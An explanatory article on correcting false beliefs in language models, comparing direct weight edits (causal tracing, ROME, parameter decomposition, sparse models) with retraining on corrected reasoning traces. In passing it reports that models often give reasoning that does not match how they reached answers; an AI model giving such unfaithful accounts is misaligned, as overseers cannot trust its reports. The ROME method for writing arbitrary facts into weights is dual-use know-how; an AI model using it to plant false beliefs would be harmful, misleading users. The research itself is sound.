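# Correcting False Beliefs in a Language Model: Editing Its Weights or Retraining on Corrected Reasoning

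## What a false belief in a model is, and two ways to correct it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It learns facts about the world, along with some falsehoods, from training on a very large body of text. A false belief is a false proposition that the model treats as true in its answers and reasoning. It may lead to one wrong answer or many, depending on how much else relies on it.

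Engineers can correct such a belief in two ways. They can work out how the model's weights encode it, calculate what change to make to them, and apply that change. Or they can sample the reasoning the model writes before it answers, correct the false premise there, and train the model further on the corrected text, which doesn't require knowing how the weights encode the belief.

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, imagine a model that has learned that fish have gills and that swallows fly as if swimming. It combines the two into the belief that swallows are fish, so it answers "yes" when asked whether swallows have gills. They present the example as conceptual, but Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, had asked a real question-answering model, Macaw, the same question, and it answered "yes". When they put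 "Swallows are not fish" before the question, Macaw answered "no". The change is consistent with the wrong answer having come from a belief about fish. This is weak evidence, though, because the word "not" in a prompt may make a model more likely to answer "no" whatever it believes about swallows.

### Weights, activations and written reasoning

A network's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine what the network computes. They stay the same from one question to the next. Activations are the numbers the network produces while it processes an input, and they change with the input.

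Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of layers, a few dozen of them in a model of modest size. At each token's position the network keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. A layer has two parts that work on it. The attention part moves information between positions, so that what the network computes at "gills" can draw on "swallows" earlier in the question. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the list at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the stream; each adds its output to what is there:

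stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Because of this arrangement, researchers can record the stream at one layer, add something to it or swap in a recording from another input, and see whether the answer changes. In *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Hase, who studies beliefs in language models, explains to Filan that a concept tends to correspond to a direction in the space of activations, which is a particular combination of many neurons. Researchers therefore usually can't look for a single "fish" neuron to switch off.

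During training, software uses gradients to compute how much to raise or lower each weight so that a given piece of text becomes more probable. Fine-tuning repeats this process on an already trained model with a smaller, chosen set of examples. It is an imprecise way to change a single fact. In Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023), Eric Mitchell, then a doctoral student working on model editing, gives the example of teaching a model that Rishi Sunak has become Britain's prime minister. If the weights change too little, the model gives Sunak's name only for one particular wording of the question. If they change too much, it also gives his name when asked about the prime minister of India.

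A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a model writes before giving its answer. Researchers call a trace faithful when it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Hase told Filan that models often give plausible explanations that do not match how they reached their answers.

### Belief, knowledge and core knowledge

Niwa and colleagues define a belief as any proposition the model considers true, whereas knowledge must also be true. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, prefer the word "belief" for another reason. On the traditional view, knowledge requires justification, and it is hard to say what would justify a language model in believing anything.

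A definition based on what a model "considers" true still needs a test, and Kassner and colleagues offer one. They say a system believes a proposition if it answers consistently when the question is reworded and also gets the proposition's implications right, given its other beliefs. A model that answers "yes" to "Is a swallow a fish?" and "no" to "Is the swallow a kind of fish?" has no settled belief about whether swallows are fish, so an engineer trying to correct that belief has no definite target.

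Models have come closer to passing this test. In 2021, Hase and colleagues found that models of about 100 million weights gave consistent answers to paraphrases less than 70 percent of the time. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran a more demanding test. They gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 different outputs, including a stated probability, a yes-or-no decision and a bet at fixed odds. They used some of these outputs to infer a single number for the model's degree of belief in that case, then used that number to predict the other outputs. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out outputs well, with a concordance index of 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is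 chance and 1 is perfect. Weaker models scored much lower.

That is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for what strong models do. It is less direct evidence about the swallow belief, because these cases concern uncertain situations described in the prompt, and the swallow belief is supposed to be stored in the weights. Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs shift while a model reasons. When a model contradicts itself, somebody still has to decide which statement reflects its belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that an animal's actions help to settle what it believes, whereas a model that only converses takes no actions other than making statements. In practice, an engineer has to rely on the pattern across many answers.

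A model can form false beliefs without being trained on false text. Niwa and colleagues distinguish explicit beliefs, which appear in the training data, from implicit ones, which the model constructs itself, as in the swallow case. When they had three models generate the beliefs behind their wrong answers, only 20 to 30 percent of the wording overlapped with the training data. They conclude that the models had mostly constructed these beliefs. The overlap may understate how much came from the training data, since a generated sentence can express an old idea in new words.

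Beliefs also differ in how much depends on them. A model could be wrong about the band Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club and get little else wrong. The belief that swallows are fish affects answers about their gills, scales, eggs, breathing and where to look for a nest. Beliefs on which many other answers depend can be called core knowledge. Hase and colleagues mapped this dependence by changing one belief at a time in a model and recording which other answers changed. Some beliefs influenced a large fraction of all the others. Many of the links made no logical sense, so a belief can influence many of a model's other answers even if it isn't central to the subject.

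### Four causes of a wrong answer

If a model wrongly answers "yes" when asked whether swallows have gills, a false belief is only one possible cause. The model may believe that swallows are fish and reason correctly from that premise, in which case the premise needs changing. But it may instead lack the relevant fact, fail to retrieve a fact it has, or make a mistake in reasoning from true premises.

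When a model is missing a fact, it has no false belief to remove, and the remedy is more text on the subject, a larger model, or a lookup in an outside source. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) separates facts that never appeared in training from facts that appeared but were lost because the model has a limited number of weights, and it gives a bound for the second kind. Suppose a model has B bits of memory for M unrelated facts, each with K equally likely answers. If B/M is below log₂ K, some errors are unavoidable, even on facts the model saw in training. With 1,024 possible answers per fact, the threshold is ten bits per fact. The bound assumes the facts have no patterns the model can use, so it does not apply to a fact like the class of a swallow, which a model can infer from wings and feathers.

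Retrieval failures are common. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, and as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two in each direction (what did Oasis do at the Boardwalk, and who played there first). They sampled responses repeatedly and counted a success when most were correct. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning, and 11 to 12 percent with it. Reasoning let such models recall 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most a fifth of those they had not encoded. Developers take care to include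 Wikipedia in training, so models probably lack facts from other sources more often. Even so, a wrong answer does not always mean that the model lacks the fact.

When a model already stores a fact but fails to recall it, practice in recalling it helps more than writing it into the weights again. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own occasional correct answers, makes stored facts easier to recall without adding new ones. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) found, across 16 models and seven languages, that supplying only the first token of the right answer as a hint corrected a large share of errors.

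The causes can overlap, so that a model has a false belief and an unretrieved truth at the same time. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, asked four small open models who holds various offices. Among the facts where a model could produce the current name, it still preferred the previous office-holder in 4 to 10 percent of cases. Adding a date to the question ("As of 2024") brought out the newer name in 61 to 81 percent of these conflicting cases. Similarly, a correction that adds "swallows are birds" without changing "swallows are fish" may leave both in the weights, and the model may still prefer the old one.

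A model that reasons by a faulty procedure may not rely on any false facts. It could write that swallows are vertebrates, that some vertebrates have gills, and that swallows therefore have gills. Correcting its beliefs about swallows would not help; it needs training on sound steps, or a repair to the mechanism that carries them out. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) separates such logical errors from invented or contradicted premises in failed mathematical proofs. When the models had no outside material, logical errors dominated for every model, and the most common kind was an inference that its premises did not support. Proofs depend more on logic than everyday questions do, so the proportion of logical errors should not carry over to questions about birds.

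### The two routes, step by step

Either route goes through four steps: find the errors, diagnose their cause, change the model, and verify the result.

To correct the belief by editing weights, an engineer first asks the model many questions about swallows and notices that the wrong answers cluster around gills, scales and fins. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, may help by indicating whether the model treats "a swallow is a fish" as true. The engineer then intervenes on the activations while the model processes "swallow", and looks for the layers and weights that supply "fish". Finally, the engineer makes a weight edit, which is a calculated change to only those weights. Rank-one editing, for example, rewrites one weight matrix so that "swallow" retrieves "bird". This method depends on an accurate account of how the network encodes the belief.

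To correct a false belief by retraining, the engineer first samples many of the model's reasoning traces for questions it gets wrong and looks for a recurring premise. If "swallows are fish" appears before the answers about both gills and scales, it is a likely cause. When the premises are true but the conclusions do not follow, the fault lies in the reasoning procedure. Niwa and colleagues automate the search by having the model fill in the statement that would lead from the question to its wrong answer. The engineer then replaces the false premise, has the reasoning redone from that point, and fine-tunes the model on the result. The weakness of this method is that a trace may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what produced the answer. The engineer may then correct a sentence that had no effect on the answer.

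The same checks apply to both methods. Hase and colleagues illustrate them with the statement that a viper is a vertebrate, and they are easy to adapt to swallows. The corrected model should say that a swallow is a bird however the question is worded. It should also infer that swallows have lungs and no scales; researchers call such changes in other beliefs ripple effects. Its answers about related facts that do not depend on the correction, such as where swallows spend the winter, should not change, and neither should its answers about unrelated subjects, such as Chile.

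Adding a sentence to the prompt, like the one that turned Macaw's "yes" into "no", changes the activations for that input but not the weights. Hase and colleagues observe that after this kind of fix, the false belief remains for any question asked without the added sentence.

The retraining route treats the model as a black box in the sense that nobody needs to understand its inner workings. Fine-tuning changes the weights, as an edit does, but the gradient determines the changes, so nobody has to know which weights hold the belief. The engineer still needs permission to train the model, either with direct access to the weights or through a fine-tuning service that the developer offers. Niwa and colleagues' method also requires the probabilities that the model assigns to its words. Outsiders who can only sample answers can complete the first two steps, much as Calderon and colleagues did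 with GPT-5, but must leave changing the model to the developer.

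## Reading what a model's weights encode

If engineers could read a network's weights, they could find a false belief about swallows before the model gave anyone a wrong answer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes a proposal called microscope AI, which takes this idea further. Developers would train a model on a large body of data, use transparency tools to read out what it had learned, and then act on that knowledge themselves instead of deploying the model.

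No such tools exist for a whole large language model, but researchers have built them for small models. They tend to split the weights into parts, describe what each part does, and test each description by changing the part and checking whether the model's output changes as predicted. The test is necessary because it is easy to write a plausible description of almost any part of a network.

### Why single neurons and weights are hard to read

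Many neurons in a language model are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. A neuron might be active on both the names of birds and dates in legal documents, so a researcher who sees that it is active learns little about what the model is representing.

The usual explanation is superposition. A model represents many more things than it has neurons, or numbers in its residual stream, so it gives them overlapping directions. In a stream of 256 numbers, only 256 directions can be exactly perpendicular, but thousands can be nearly so. The overlap does little harm as long as few directions are in use at once, because a layer that reads one direction picks up only a little of the others.

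The same crowding affects the connections between parts. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* analyses a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. The parts here are tokens, positions and the features of a transcoder, a more readable stand-in for the MLP. Multiplying the matrices along each route through the network gives each pair of parts a "virtual weight", which is the direct effect of one on the other. The 2.9 million trained weights determine about 331 million virtual weights, so training cannot set each virtual weight separately, and some come out large for no useful reason. Interference weights are the virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

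The model correctly completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE by adding "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to an output is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The attention part scores "ely" highest, and the MLP scores "ATION" highest. "E" gets the highest total because every route gives it a fairly high score, while the wrong top choices differ from route to route.

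A researcher reading the weights one at a time could not see this. The size of a virtual weight is a poor guide to its usefulness, so the analysis measures two other quantities. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities over a large sample of text. Helpfulness is how much the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, rises when the weight is removed. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token, and it was harmful. Removing the least effective 70 percent of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of loss), and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.1. Even so, this single-layer model had more helpful virtual weights than the 2.9 million weights it started with, which leaves millions of connections to read.

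Interference also creates links in the weights that look like false beliefs but that the model doesn't act on. The link from "IN" to "utions", for example, joins two things that don't belong together, but it isn't a belief under the test that Kassner and colleagues propose, which is based on answers. Anyone who searched raw weights for falsehoods would find a great many of these links.

### Splitting the weights into simple parts

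Since neurons make poor units, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use an optimiser to look for better ones. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. It takes a weight matrix W and writes it as a sum:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term UVᵀ is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. It measures how strongly the incoming activations point along V, its read direction, and adds U, its write direction, to the output in that proportion. If a single subcomponent encoded the false belief that swallows are fish, V would match the activations for "swallow" and U would push the output towards "fish". Δ is the remainder, which the training procedure keeps small. With Δ included, the terms add up exactly to W.

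A matrix can be written as a sum in many ways, most of them meaningless. The method chooses among them by requiring that the model need as few subcomponents as possible on any one input. A second network, trained alongside the subcomponents, assigns each of them an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent at that token should not change the output, and a value of 1 means that it cannot be removed. Another penalty discourages subcomponents that matter on a large share of inputs, because such a subcomponent may combine several unrelated mechanisms.

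To test the importance values, the software multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m, which can take any value from g to 1:

W′ = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + m₂U₂V₂ᵀ + …

An important subcomponent therefore stays at full strength, while an unimportant one may be on, off or anywhere in between. With W′ in place of W, the model should still give nearly the same output probabilities. There are too many combinations of masks to try them all, so the software tries random ones and also runs an adversarial search for the combination that changes those probabilities the most.

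The test has to be this harsh because a milder one would pass a fake decomposition that Braun and colleagues describe. Suppose someone invents a separate component for every text in the training data, makes it reproduce the model's output on that text, and marks it as unimportant everywhere else. With all the unimportant components switched off, the output is perfect on every text, even though the components are just a lookup table and don't explain how the model works. The fake fails the harsher test because switching some of the unimportant components back on interferes with the output and makes it wrong.

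Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million weights, which they had trained on a public collection of text. They decomposed 24 matrices, which held about 28 million of the weights, but not the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. This produced roughly 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which about 205 mattered at any one token. Many had a recognisable role. For example, one was active on opening angle brackets and another on words such as "and", "or" and "but".

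With only the important subcomponents switched on, the loss rose from 2.71 to about 3, a level the original model had reached after roughly a tenth of its training. The simplified model therefore lacks a good deal of what the original learned later. If models learn rare facts late, the missing part could contain much of what an engineer looking for false beliefs would want to see. The decomposition also fails under a long search for damaging masks. The divergence from the original model's outputs (zero would mean no difference) was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40 after 320. Braun and colleagues do not think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, because an adversary can exploit random noise in unused parts of the network, but they have not settled how much robustness is enough.

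One of their examples shows how misleading a simple explanation can be. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents alone raised this to 0.895. They formed two pathways, one that carried a signal for femaleness forward from "princess" and one that responded to the verb "lost" and made a pronoun more likely. Under adversarial masking, however, the probability fell below 0.0005. An account that held up much better, with a probability of 0.443, needed 150 subcomponents, and Braun and colleagues did not try to explain them all. They suspect that, for the same reason, much of the earlier work on circuits, the small subnetworks responsible for particular behaviours, has underestimated how many parts are involved.

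### A manual edit, compared with fine-tuning

Understanding a part of a model should make it possible to change that part. Braun and colleagues looked for subcomponents that are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons elsewhere. They chose one of the several they found, kept its read direction, and replaced its write direction with one that strongly favours the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, without having been trained to do so.

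They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning of the same matrix, using a small trainable addition called a LoRA adapter. They trained one adapter on 10 examples and another on 947, with a penalty for changing anything else. The 10-example adapter did less damage than the manual edit to the text around emoticons, but more to unrelated text. The 947-example adapter did less damage than the manual edit to both. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* calls the edit's side effects "similarly low" but acknowledges that fine-tuning still performs better.

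In this small trial of the two routes for correcting a model, retraining did better once it had enough examples, but the result is not decisive. Braun and colleagues used the first editing technique they tried, and a better one might close the gap. However, they say they picked emoticons because the model happened to have a few subcomponents devoted to them, which made the manual edit easier. The decomposition also helped retraining, because the adapters were trained on examples where the chosen subcomponent mattered. An engineer could therefore use a decomposition to find good training examples, even if fine-tuning makes the change.

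Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, need less because they decompose only the parts that process chosen inputs and put everything else into one large remainder. They extracted the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7 percent of the computation a full decomposition takes. In a 12-layer model, they removed and rewired sequences that the model had memorised, and they report negligible side effects on other inputs. A memorised sequence is closer to a stored fact than an emoticon is, but a model can recite a sentence without using its content for anything else.

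In a comment on *[Linkpost] Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the Alignment Forum post announcing the method, one reader objects that it relies on parts that matter on only a few tokens, while the circuits most worth understanding may be used on many. This objection matters less for a narrow belief about swallows, which a model rarely uses, than for core knowledge. Even for core knowledge it isn't decisive, because the method penalises parts that matter on many tokens but can still find them. Braun and colleagues found two subcomponents that matter on more than 96 percent of tokens and together direct attention to recent words.

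### Training a model to be easier to read

Researchers can also train a model that is less tangled from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. They kept every entry at first and then gradually fewer, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over many neurons. Ordinary models, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, are called dense.

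To see whether this helped, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it when every other part of the network was frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss. The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention channel copies that distinction to the place where the string ends.

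Freezing everything outside the circuit at its average tests only one setting of those other parts, so Braun and colleagues' criticism of earlier circuits may apply here. Gao and colleagues also checked the reverse and found that removing the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance, but they agree that their test is imperfect. Drori has since trained similar models and titled a post about them *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, meaning that the circuits may not match the model's real computation.

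Better evidence comes from a prediction that Gao and colleagues made about another circuit, which detects whether a Python list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average, causing the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. In this case, reading the mechanism revealed an error that was not apparent from ordinary use.

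Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, more zeros make it easier to read and worse at predicting text. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both readability and prediction, but Gao and colleagues have had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, and conclude that training a readable frontier model this way is infeasible.

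A new sparse model would also not reveal what is wrong with an existing dense one. As a partial remedy, the researchers trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with linear maps ("bridges") to translate activations between them. When they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and translated the change across, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the wrong mark. These results are preliminary and cover two simple behaviours in a four-layer model. In a comment on leogao's announcement of the work, *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it would scale to larger circuits, such as those for a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

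### How many weights have a short description

Researchers chose to look for the circuits above. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers and checked how many have a single short description of when they matter.

For each weight, their software sets it to zero and records where in a body of text the model's predictions change most. A language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, looks at those places and writes up to 100 candidate descriptions as small computer programs. One description might be "the current token is *import* or *from*". The software then removes the weight everywhere except where the description holds, and measures how much of the lost performance comes back. This is the recovery. It also does the opposite, keeping the weight only where the description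 does not hold, to get the inverse. The score is the lower of two numbers:

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

If keeping the weight where its description holds restores 90 percent of the lost performance, and keeping it everywhere else restores 10 percent, the score is 0.9. A weight passes if it scores at least 0.75 and its description holds at no more than half of the positions in the text. Without that limit, the description "always" would restore all of the lost performance without explaining what the weight does.

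They tested Gao and colleagues' sparse model, two models that Drori trained on simple stories (one sparse, one dense), and Pythia-70m, an ordinary small dense model. The table gives the percentage of sampled weights that passed when the software scored the descriptions on the text used to write them, on new text, and on ten further samples with allowance for chance.

| Model | Original text | New text | Ten further samples |
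|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In their abstract, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that 12 to 31 percent of a sparse model's weights have a single short description, but that range does not match any one column of their results. On the strictest test, the figures are 10 to 15 percent for the sparse models and at most 1.5 percent for the dense ones. The strict test is needed because 12 percent of Pythia-70m's weights seemed to have a good description until the software tried those descriptions on other text.

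Replacing the language model that writes the descriptions changed the absolute figures by up to 30 percentage points, although the sparse models' figures were always higher. The true share could also be higher, because the descriptions can refer only to nearby tokens. One weight in the circuit for quotation marks scored −0.98 when the description could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use the previous eight. A program of this kind cannot easily test whether a passage is about a bird, so a weight that mattered only in such passages would probably count as having no description.

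### From a mechanism to a list of beliefs

A description in this sense specifies when a weight matters but not what it does. Even a full account of what it does would describe a mechanism, such as copying a quotation mark forward or favouring "her" after "princess". But microscope AI requires propositions that someone can check against the facts, such as "swallows are fish". Goodfire gives "Paris is the capital of France" as an example of what weights might encode, but the parts that Braun and colleagues trace in detail deal with pronouns, brackets, grammar and emoticons.

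The difference in size partly explains this. The models that researchers can decompose are so small that they may have few settled beliefs. Braun and colleagues decomposed a model smaller than those that Hase and colleagues found to be inconsistent across paraphrases. Researchers cannot yet decompose the larger models that do have stable beliefs. A researcher needed about a day to interpret each of Gao and colleagues' simplest circuits, even after software had isolated it, so listing a large model's beliefs would require automating that work.

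Larger decompositions might not close the gap, because a belief may have no part of its own. If "swallows are fish" is what Niwa and colleagues call an implicit belief, the weights may link swallows with swimming and swimming with gills, yet contain nothing that corresponds to the conclusion. Anyone reading the weights would have to work out what the parts imply together, for every question someone might ask. Gao and colleagues raise the more general possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways no simple description can capture.

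None of these studies reports a false belief that researchers discovered by reading weights alone, though there may be such a case elsewhere. The bracket error was a new discovery, but it was a faulty procedure, not a false belief. Braun and colleagues also found signs that their model predicts "his" unless something in the text indicates a woman. That is close to an assumption about the world, but they found it by comparing two sentences they had written for the purpose. Vigouroux and Sharkey's method also requires someone to choose the inputs in advance. So does causal tracing, a widely used technique for locating a stored fact, which starts from a statement the researcher already has in mind.

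## Locating a stored fact and rewriting it

An engineer who suspects that a model believes swallows are fish could correct it without reading all of its weights, by finding where the model retrieves that belief and changing what it retrieves. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) proposed causal tracing for the first step and Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) for the second. Many later editing methods keep ROME's account of how a model stores facts but calculate the edit differently.

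### The MLP as a memory

An MLP works in two stages. A first matrix, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the residual stream at one token's position into the activations of the MLP's neurons. A second matrix, W, turns those activations into the output that the layer adds to the stream. Meng and colleagues treat the pattern of neuron activations as a key, k, and the output as the value, v, that the layer stores under that key:

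v = Wk

After a model processes the word "swallow", the key identifies the subject and the value holds some of its attributes. One matrix W can store many such pairs. If no key is a linear combination of the others, some W returns every value exactly. When there are too many pairs for this condition to hold, even the best W usually leaves some error. The idea of using a matrix as a memory dates from the 1970s.

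Geva and colleagues had proposed a finer-grained version in 2021, in which each neuron has its own key (the input pattern that activates it) and value (the column of W that it adds to the output). Benz, Stöpler and colleagues point out in *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) that a layer in this version can hold only as many pairs as it has neurons, whereas ROME's version has no such limit because any pattern of activations can serve as a key. ROME's version is better suited to editing if, as superposition suggests, no single neuron represents swallows.

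These models process text from left to right, so the activations at "swallow" in "A swallow is a kind of" cannot depend on the words that follow. The layer therefore retrieves the same value whether the rest of the sentence is about gills, food or winter quarters. An edit replaces that whole value, so it can easily disturb attributes the engineer wanted to keep.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing measures which activations matter when a model recalls a fact. It takes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", and runs the model on it in three ways:

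1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally while the software records every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", before they reach the first layer. The model loses track of what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the software adds the noise again but puts back one activation from the clean run, at one token and one layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

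The importance of the activation is the amount of probability it brings back:

indirect effect = P(answer) in the restored run − P(answer) in the corrupted run

Repeating the restored run for every token and layer produces a map of where the information about the subject passes through the network.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, had completed correctly. Adding noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss. Late activations at the end of the prompt also mattered, which is unsurprising because the model is about to answer there, but the effect at the subject's last token was a new discovery.

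To find out which part of the layer was responsible, Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. Restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored about ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs recovered 1.6. When they restored early activations but held the MLPs at their corrupted values, the lowest layers lost their effect, which suggests that these layers matter because later MLPs use their output. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up the subject's attributes and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

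The average does not hold for every fact. When the model named the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not the last word of the name. The method also needs strong noise. With noise a third as large, the answer's probability barely fell, so restoring any activation could recover little.

### Calculating the edit

ROME changes the weight matrix W in the MLP of one middle layer. The edit requires a key vector k that represents the subject and a new value vector v that makes the model give the new answer.

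To obtain k, the software runs the model on several short random passages, each followed by the subject's name, and averages the neuron activations at the last token of the name. To obtain v, it uses gradient descent to find an MLP output that makes the new answer probable, without changing any weights yet. The search penalizes changes to how the model completes "[subject] is a", to help preserve the model's general idea of the subject. This penalty suits an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, but it would work against correcting the swallow, because the false belief shows in how the model completes "A swallow is a". An engineer would have to drop the penalty or use a different phrase.

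The formula for the edit follows from treating W as a memory. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the keys that the layer already stores, and V a matrix of the corresponding values. ROME assumes that training chose W to make the squared error between WK and V as small as possible. At that minimum,

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The edited matrix W′ should also keep this error as small as possible, but it must satisfy W′k = v. The standard technique for minimising under a constraint introduces a vector of unknowns, L (the Lagrange multipliers), and gives

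W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Lkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second eliminates V, which nobody can observe. With C written for KKᵀ, and since C is symmetric,

(W′ − W)C = Lkᵀ

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. The constraint W′k = v then determines L:

L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator is the gap between the new value and what the layer currently returns for k. The denominator is a single number that scales the change to close the gap exactly. C describes which keys are common. The keys from training are unavailable, so the software estimates C from the keys produced when the model processes a sample of Wikipedia. The change to W is a rank-one matrix, like each of Braun and colleagues' subcomponents.

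To illustrate the formula with a two-dimensional memory, let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, and let the edit assign the value v = (0, 1) to the key k = (1, 0).

- Wk = (1, 0), so v − Wk = (−1, 1).
- (C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 1, so L = (−1, 1).
- L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0).
- W′ therefore has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The edited matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended. Its output for (0, 1) is unchanged, because that key is perpendicular to (1, 0). But the key (0.6, 0.8), which used to return (0.6, 0.8), now returns (0, 1.4). If (1, 0) stood for swallows and (0.6, 0.8) for swifts, correcting a fact about swallows would also change what the model retrieves about swifts.

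C can reduce this kind of damage. The edit shifts the value of any other key q by L multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀq, and C⁻¹ makes that factor smaller for common keys. Suppose the direction (0.6, 0.8) carries ten times as much weight in C as the direction perpendicular to it. The same edit then sends (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.51, 0.89), much closer to where it was. But it now also moves (0, 1) to about (0.64, 0.36). With only two dimensions, protecting the value of one key makes the edit change the value of another. A real MLP has thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room to avoid this, but it also stores many more facts.

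### Efficacy, generalisation and locality

Researchers usually judge an edit by three tests, whose names vary between papers. Efficacy, or reliability, is whether the model gives the new answer to the question the engineer edited. Generalisation, or generality, is whether it also does so when someone rewords the question. Locality, or specificity, is whether its other answers stay the same. Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, define all three by comparing the edited model f′ with the original model f:

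f′(x) = the new answer, if x is the edited question or an equivalent wording

f′(x) = f(x), if x is unrelated to the edit

Each score is the share of questions of the relevant kind for which the equation holds. This definition leaves out questions that are neither equivalent nor unrelated, so none of the three tests checks ripple effects, such as a changed answer about a swallow's lungs.

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that each specify a false edit, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They chose falsehoods because the unedited model gives them low probability, so a success can be attributed to the edit. To measure efficacy and generalisation, they counted how often the edited model gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one. To measure locality, they prompted the model about neighbouring subjects that share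 the true attribute, such as another physicist, and counted how often the true answer remained more probable. The table shows these percentages for GPT-2 XL, edited for one fact at a time.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
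| MEND, a learned editor | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

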